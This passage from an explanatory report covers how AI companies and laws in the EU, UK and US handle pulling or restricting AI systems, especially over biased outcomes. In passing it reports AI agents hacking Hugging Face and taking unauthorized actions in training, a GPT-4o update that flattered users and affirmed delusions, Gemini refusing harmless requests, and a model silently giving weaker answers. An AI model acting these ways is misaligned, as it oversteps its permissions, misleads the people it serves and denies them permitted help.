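Nobody outside government has a clear way to challenge such a decision. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people who think a public body has misused a freedom of information exemption can complain and have the law enforced. She said the transparency standard uses the same exemptions but provides no such means of complaint or enforcement.

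DWP also published the record late, in December 2025, more than three and a half years after the model went into use. The record's only information on disparities between groups is a link to the fairness assessment that the department had published five months earlier.

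## How do AI companies decide to pull or restrict a system?

AI companies mostly pull or restrict a product after outsiders complain about it, often within days, and they tend to choose the narrowest measure that will deal with the complaint. Their written safety policies play a limited part. These policies deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and apparently none sets a level of unequal treatment between groups at which the company must act.

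Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can usually see what a system did and when it changed, but not how the company reached its decision, because private companies don't have to answer freedom of information requests.

### What each measure can undo

The table lists the main options in rough order of severity.

| Measure | What the company does | What it can stop | What it leaves in place |
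|---|---|---|---|
| Changing instructions or filters | Rewrites the standing instructions a chatbot receives, or blocks certain requests and answers | A known kind of bad output, within hours | The model's underlying tendency, which users may still find a way to trigger |
| Disabling a feature | Switches off one function | All further output from that function | The model behind it, which other products may use |
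| Rollback | Puts the previous version back | Faults that arrived with the update | Faults that the earlier version already had |
| Limiting access | Admits only some users, such as subscribers or vetted partners | Use by everyone else | Misuse by the people it admits |
| Ending the service | Turns the system off for everyone | All further use through the company | Copies that other people hold |

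None of these measures reverses what has already happened. By the time a company acts, people may have shared a fake image or followed bad advice, and an employer may have rejected an applicant. Ofqual had the CAGs to fall back on, but a developer often doesn't know what its customers decided using its model.

A company also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the company. The company can take down its own copy, release a corrected version and ask other websites to stop distributing the old one, but it cannot delete copies that people have downloaded. Filters on the company's servers do not apply to those copies, and users can retrain the model to weaken its built-in safeguards.

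This permanence also has advantages. Users of an open model do not lose access to it overnight, unlike Anthropic's customers, who lost two models on 12 June 2026 when the company disabled them worldwide to comply with a US government directive. Outside researchers can also examine an open model's internal workings and try to correct them.

Companies can also act before release by pausing training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes two examples. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred behaviour, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused work in some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them. Two independent testing organisations published analyses of the OpenAI incident,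 and Anthropic agreed to an outside review, so the public will not have to rely entirely on the companies' accounts. Customers did not lose a product in either case.

### Google's pause on images of people

The best-known voluntary withdrawal over how a system treated different groups is Google's pause on pictures of people in its Gemini chatbot. Google had launched the image feature about three weeks earlier. Images that gave historical figures the wrong ethnicity went viral, and critics complained that Gemini was playing down or leaving out white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that same week, on 22 February 2024, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

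The next day, Google gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). First, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

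Google explained the disparity almost as soon as it withdrew the feature. It said it had tried to correct a bias in image models, which tend to show only one type of person, and had applied the correction too widely. Outsiders could see the faulty images, but the explanation of the cause came from Google itself. Raghavan gave no error rates and did not explain why testing before the launch had missed the problem.

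The pause was also less disruptive than withdrawing a whole product. Gemini still answered questions, and Google could leave the underlying image model, Imagen 2, in use elsewhere. A wrong picture can offend people, but it does not decide whether someone gets a job or a university place.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is unusually well documented. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, a tendency to please the user that researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

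By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could go from the mildest measure to starting a rollback in less than a day because it still had a working earlier version.

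OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval can also reward flattery.

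OpenAI had run several kinds of checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality | Results looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in extended use | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | They did not block the launch |
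| A/B test | A small group of users, compared with users of the existing version | Users seemed to like the update |

The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like being flattered. A larger test of the same kind could have made the company even more confident in its mistake.

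OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the problems were hard to measure and the A/B test results looked good. It named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples. It did not mention unequal treatment of different groups, although the same procedure could cover it.

OpenAI's own account is the only evidence for the testers' warnings, the internal debate and the role of the new reward signal, though the public complaints and the rollback can be confirmed independently. The account is fairly credible about the warnings, because admitting to them made OpenAI look worse.

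### Users who wanted a model back

Public pressure can also undo a withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and some preferred GPT-4o's warmer style.

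OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. It said it did so because newer models now offered more control over personality and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even 0.1% would be about 500,000 people if the user base was the size OpenAI had reported in April 2025.

OpenAI did not present the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT as a response to harm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained available after February through the API, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models. A person who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT could therefore still encounter it in another company's app.

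Routine retirements are much more common than emergency withdrawals, and they are not evidence that companies act on harm. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90 days because of limited use.

A rollback can also remove something useful. In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's automatic router for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. The router decided which queries to send to slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Withdrawing it also removed a safety feature that depended on it. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. But The Decoder pointed out that reasoning models were expensive to run, and that their use by free users had risen from under 1% to 7% with the router. User feedback and cost both favoured withdrawal, so outsiders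 cannot tell how much each mattered.

### Grok, Instagram and Google Earth in 2026

The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were only partly voluntary. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. X announced new limits late on 14 January, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and while California and other authorities were investigating. The company had at first answered journalists' questions about the problem with "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026).

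X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and had blocked the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. According to the statement quoted by DW, the country block applied to both the Grok account and Grok within X. X also said it had limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, whom it could hold accountable for abuse.

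Journalists from the Associated Press tested the restrictions the next morning. Free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's separate website and app, which contradicted the claim that only subscribers could edit images. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis, but this does not prove that the country block had failed, because the block applied only where such images were illegal. A company may announce a restriction on one route into a system while others remain open, and only outside testing will reveal this.

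Two withdrawals in July 2026 were simpler. On 7 July Meta launched an image model, Muse Image, with a feature that let people create pictures of any adult who had a public Instagram account. Meta did not notify the people in the pictures, who had to opt out if they objected, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities protested, and The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported that a Hollywood union was among the critics. Meta removed the feature on 10 July, saying in an update to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark", a phrase Google had also used about Gemini.

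At the end of that month, Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated artificial satellite images, then announced its removal a day later. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that journalists, media literacy experts and analysts who use public satellite images to check news reports had warned of deepfakes. Google replied that it watermarked the images and did not show them to other users in the main version of Google Earth. But its stated reason for the withdrawal, quoted in Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), was that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules.

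| Product | Time from launch to action | What the company stopped | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images | About three weeks | Pictures of people | The chatbot and other pictures |
| GPT-4o update | Three days after full release | The updated version | The previous version |
| Muse Image | Three days | Pictures based on other people's Instagram accounts | The image model |
| Google Earth images | One day | The image generator | Google Earth |

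In all four cases, users could recognise the fault in a single output and post it online. The company could also remove the fault without losing much revenue. Neither is true of a model that rates one group of job applicants slightly lower than another. As with visa refusals, the difference appears only when somebody compares many cases.

### Mythos and the limits of safety frameworks

Large AI developers have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A typical policy names dangerous capabilities, commits the company to testing for them, and sets out the protections required if a model has them.

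Anthropic's version is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence. For legal compliance, the company uses a more specific definition that includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It explained the decision in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

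Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company had assessed chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and the automation of AI research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It chose to restrict the system because of cyberattacks.

Anthropic had discretion, so it could respond to a danger that its policy had no binding rule for. The same discretion means that another company with the same evidence, or Anthropic itself later, could release a similar model without breaking the policy. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its judgements about what models can do increasingly depended on subjective assessments.

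Outside sources support the technical claim. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the public evidence showed a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The programmer Simon Willison also considered the risks credible and the delay acceptable. Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous output of models of this class before it could widen access to them. The account of how Anthropic weighed the options still comes from the company itself.

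Anthropic soon lifted the public restriction and instead limited what most users could do with the model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. It gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

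Fable 5 had a hidden limit under which it could deliberately give weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Other restrictions openly passed the request to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers objected, and the day after the launch the company agreed to make the limit visible. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that users would see this every time.

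The 0.03% figure was also Anthropic's own estimate, and users had no good way to check it while the restriction was invisible. They could not tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate limit. A hidden restriction could affect some groups of users more than others without any of them noticing.

Two days later, a US government directive forced Anthropic to disable both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow method of bypassing its safeguards. It also suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such methods. The US government lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

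### No threshold for unequal outcomes

No current company framework appears to set a numerical limit on unequal outcomes between groups, and most were never meant to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses company policies against 65 criteria from risk management, describes them as policies on catastrophic risks. A model could therefore pass every threshold in such a policy and still treat men and women differently.

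An exception is most likely among companies that take a broader approach. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain that NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, applies its existing risk framework to advanced AI, although it was not developing frontier models when it published the document. Cohere (2025) designed its framework around selling models to other businesses. Both approaches leave more room to treat discrimination as a risk. But a framework can name discrimination as a risk without stating how large a disparity must be before the company restricts a model.

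Companies have some reason to keep the subject separate. The frameworks cover harms that may be irreversible, and listing every possible fault would make them less useful for that purpose. A general-purpose model also has no single disparity to measure. It might treat applicants equally when sorting CVs for nursing jobs but not for engineering jobs, and its developer may not know which customers use it for either.

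*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws the boundary differently, counting biased outputs that increase inequality among the safety risks of frontier AI, alongside cyberattacks and harmful content. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback also weakens the practical objection, because it allowed a fault to block a launch even if the fault was neither catastrophic nor exactly measurable.

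Anthropic did test Mythos Preview for bias, using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give too little information to answer, and the correct response is to point that out instead of relying on a stereotype. Others give enough information to answer.

| Model | Correct, too little information | Correct, enough information | Bias score, too little information | Bias score, enough information |
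|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 84.6% | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 88.1% | 1.41 | −0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 0.14 | −0.73 |

A bias score of zero means the errors don't consistently lean either way. A positive score means they tend to follow stereotypes, and a negative score means they tend to go against them. Mythos Preview was nearly perfect on questions that didn't give enough information to answer. On the other questions, its error rate was 15.4%, compared with 9.1% for Opus 4.6, and its lean against stereotypes was small but slightly larger than Opus 4.6's.

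Anthropic described this as some regression. It did not state a score that would have led it to delay or restrict the model, and it put the results in an appendix because it considered tests of ordinary conversation less relevant to a model with so few users. That was reasonable for a tool limited to cybersecurity. But the benchmark would be weak evidence of how even a widely available model would behave in hiring, because answering a question about two fictional people is a different task from ranking hundreds of CVs.

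### Disparities in hiring tests

Researchers can test a model for unequal treatment more directly by changing only the name on a CV. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked language models to score about 361,000 fictional CVs with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and with names that suggested the applicant's gender and race. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. For otherwise similar candidates, the differences could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

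In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether telling a model not to discriminate would prevent discrimination. Such instructions had worked in simple tests, but became unreliable when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The tests covered commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open models.

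The two studies found opposite results for Black men, which makes a general threshold harder to design. The direction of a disparity can change with the model, the job and the wording of the request, so a company could meet a limit on one test and exceed it in a customer's recruitment system. Neither study measured the decisions of real employers, who may ignore a model's score or combine it with an interview.

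Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable correction than changing the instructions. They identified patterns inside a model that represented race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was working. This reduced the differences to under 2.5% in every test, and usually to under 1%. Because the method requires access to the model's internals, an employer can apply it to an open model, but one that rents a closed model through an API must rely on the developer or on changing the instructions.

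Marks worked at Anthropic, so at least one developer had a researcher studying the problem. But no developer appears to have announced a withdrawal or a new restriction because of either study. Companies have since replaced many of the models involved, but they do this routinely, so the replacements are not evidence that they fixed the disparity.

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case of a company abandoning a hiring system over bias, and outsiders learned of it only afterwards. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had spent several years building the tool to score job applicants. The company had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected its response to particular words but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded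 the team by early 2017.

Reuters relied on five unnamed people who knew about the project. They said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company had an explanation for the disparity but could not guarantee a fix. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for jobs, and executives had lost hope in the project.

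## What law can force a company or a public body to withdraw a system?

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States appears to set a level of disparity at which an organisation must withdraw a system. But in Britain, people who show that a rule disadvantages their group don't have to explain why, and the organisation must then justify the rule. The US has equivalent rules, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing them and left enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. From December 2027, the EU will require organisations to suspend a high-risk AI system if they have reason to think it endangers people's rights.

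| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it | Who must show what | Effect of an unexplained disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Developers of high-risk AI | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | The developer judges first, and authorities can check | Withdrawal only if it points to a breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Reason to think normal use may endanger rights | The deployer judges first | Can be enough for suspension |
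| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Developers and deployers | An authority finds a breach | The authority shows the breach | Can start an evaluation |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission thinks action necessary | The Commission gives its grounds | Unlikely to be enough |
| UK Equality Act | Employers, service providers and public bodies | A rule disadvantages a protected group | The claimant shows the disadvantage, and the organisation justifies the rule | Enough to require a justification |
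| UK rules on automated decisions | Organisations that control the personal data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation shows that it provided safeguards | Not enough |
| US disparate-impact law on jobs | Employers, and possibly developers acting for them | A practice causes a disparity | The claimant shows the cause, and the employer shows business necessity | Enough to require a justification, if the claimant can trace it to a practice |
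| US rule for federal agencies | Federal agencies | High-impact AI lacks required safeguards | The agency checks itself | Not enough |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and deployers | Missing notices or records | The state attorney general shows the violation | Not enough |

### Correction, suspension and recall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

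Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20* of the EU AI Act, developers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Withdrawal here means only stopping further supply of the system, while a recall also reaches customers who already have it. A developer that can fix the fault may not need to do either.

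The Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no numerical limit, so a disparity is not in itself a breach, but an unexplained one might be evidence that the developer had not examined the data or dealt with its biases properly. A developer that learns its system presents a risk to fundamental rights must also investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

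The deployer's duty has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the developer or distributor and the authorities. If an employer noticed that a CV-ranking tool shortlisted women half as often as men with similar experience, and could not find out why, it would probably have to stop using the tool while the developer investigated.

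This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring withdrawal because of an unexplained disparity, but it has two weaknesses. EU product law counts something as a risk only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an employer could decide that a smaller gap was tolerable. The employer also makes the first judgement itself, and it may lose time and money if it suspends the tool.

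Outside authorities become involved through incident reports and investigations. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires developers to report a serious incident once they have established a link with their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule could delay the overnight fixes that AI companies prefer, but it protects evidence that claimants might need.

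An incident can be serious even if nobody is physically hurt, because the category includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft gave the example of qualified applicants losing out through a discriminatory AI selection procedure. An indirect link between the system and the breach is enough, so a developer could not avoid reporting just because a human recruiter had made the final decision. But the example assumes that the procedure was discriminatory, which somebody would have to establish first.

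Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities order the withdrawal of an AI system. If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the developer or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If they fail to do so, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 82 also lets authorities demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights.

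The European Commission has its own powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But a model's effect on one employer's shortlist of job applicants would rarely justify removing it from the whole EU market.

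The Commission has apparently not yet ordered a recall. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The incidents involved AI agents that acted without authorisation, not discrimination. Three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up this request with the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

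### Which EU rules apply now

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed much of it. The current dates appear in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Obligations on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reports and powers of the authorities (Articles 73, 79 and 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in fields such as jobs, education and credit (including Articles 20 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
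| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

These dates leave a gap, because the duty to report incidents is formally in force but covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. An authority can already investigate a hiring tool under Article 79, but the tool could breach few requirements before December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changed.

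The same amendments show that the EU can ban a specific outcome. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to supply a system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that result is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A tool that works as Grok did in January 2026 could now be unlawful in the EU under this ban. No comparable ban exists for gaps in hiring rates, and one would be harder to define because some gaps have lawful causes.

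The EU AI Act might not have covered the Ofqual model even if England had still been in the EU. Systems that evaluate students' learning can count as high-risk, but the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain

The *Equality Act 2010* (2010) binds private companies as well as public bodies, whatever technology they use. For a rule to be indirectly discriminatory under the Act, it must put people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or age, at "a particular disadvantage", and the claimant must personally suffer that disadvantage. DavidsonMorris' *Indirect Discrimination UK* explains that the organisation has a defence if it can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

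The UK Supreme Court addressed unexplained disparities in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Home Office staff had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and older candidates at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The court described the law as one way of trying to "level the playing field", and held that claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but did not have to show why.

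A machine-learning score raises the same problem as a test. If a scoring system rejects Black applicants more often and neither side can say which feature of the model is responsible, the claimants can still rely on the disparity. They must show that the system causes it, however, and individuals can lose if they failed for an unrelated reason, such as missing part of the test. An organisation that does not understand its own model may also struggle to justify it, because it would find it hard to show that a less harmful version would not work as well.

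A successful claim does not automatically end the system's use. Employment tribunals mostly award compensation and can recommend changes that would help the claimant. County courts, which hear claims about services, can issue injunctions. Courts can also issue them at the request of the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The prospect of many similar claims may be a stronger reason to withdraw a system than the remedy in any single claim.

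Settlements can also leave a system in use. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to Uber Eats after its facial recognition checks failed to match his selfies with his profile picture. The checks used Microsoft's technology, but he brought his discrimination claim against Uber, with support from the commission. Uber settled for an undisclosed sum in 2024 and kept using the checks. Because of the settlement, no tribunal decided whether the system discriminated.

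The Act applies less easily to developers than to deployers. A company that sells a scoring tool usually doesn't make the decision about the applicant, and it breaks the law by helping someone else discriminate only if it does so knowingly. This creates a poor incentive, because a developer that avoids measuring disparities may be less likely to be liable than one that measures them and keeps selling the tool.

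Public bodies have a separate duty to consider equality, so they have less excuse for not knowing whether a system is biased. On 11 August 2020, two days before the A level results, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that this excused the force. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, and the force resumed using the technology after independent tests.

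### Automated decisions after the Data (Use and Access) Act

UK data protection law used to prohibit significant, fully automated decisions, with a few exceptions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this ban with a general permission, subject to safeguards, for decisions made from 5 February 2026. Chambers explains that the restriction remains for decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

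For other significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and get a human to intervene. These rights belong to individuals, so a rejected applicant can ask a person to review the decision, but a high rejection rate for the applicant's ethnic group does not in itself break the rule. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can order an organisation to stop processing data unlawfully, so a company that refused to provide these safeguards could lose the use of its system.

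Students graded as in 2020 would still have to argue that their teachers' rankings did not amount to meaningful human involvement. If the courts agreed, the students would have a right to challenge their grades, but the model could keep running. The remaining restriction would not apply because the model used no data about health or ethnicity.

### The federal retreat in the United States

The US equivalent of indirect discrimination is called disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, the claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

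As in Britain, the claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate. The claimant must identify a particular practice, which could be difficult with a complex model, but a court may treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements. An applicant may therefore be able to challenge a score as a whole, without knowing how the model weighs each part of a CV.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, then told its staff to close such complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

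The order could not repeal Title VII, so job applicants can still sue. The retreat matters more for race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including most state education departments. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules that cover these bodies. If US students believed a state's grading model had an unjustified racial impact, they would depend on a federal agency to act, unless state law or another federal law gave them a claim.

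The US government has also changed the rules for its own AI. A 2024 White House memorandum told agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights produced significant disparities, and to stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The memorandum came unusually close to requiring withdrawal because of a disparity alone.

Its replacement, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI and requires them to stop using systems that do not comply. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum omits the earlier specific instruction to stop using a system if the agency cannot reduce the discrimination it causes. Senior officials can grant waivers, and the rule does not bind states or private companies.

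### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than the federal government by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

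The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also ends the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company that provides every required notice could have a large unexplained disparity without violating this law, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

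Goodwin (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, links the change to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay. Other places have kept or added rules on hiring. New York City requires employers to publish an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, but no audit result obliges them to stop using a tool. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

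### SafeRent, Rite Aid and a lender

Private plaintiffs have changed how SafeRent's tenant-scoring system works across the US. SafeRent sold landlords a score that rated prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of the rent. The landlord turned her down because of her score, although she had references showing that she had paid rent on time for 16 years. She and others argued that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers.

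SafeRent said landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the main housing discrimination claim against the company to proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and a judge approved the terms in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not show the score for applicants with vouchers, and an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score for those applicants. SafeRent could still score other tenants. The plaintiffs had an explanation for the disparity, so the case does not show that an unexplained disparity would have been enough.

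The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, obtained a full ban against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to produce them in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of the customers it flagged.

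The FTC had to base its case on unfairness rather than discrimination law. It had to allege that Rite Aid's conduct caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits did not outweigh. Rite Aid's ignorance of the disparity was part of the case against it, because much of the complaint was about what the company had failed to do. It had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong, and it had used poor-quality images.

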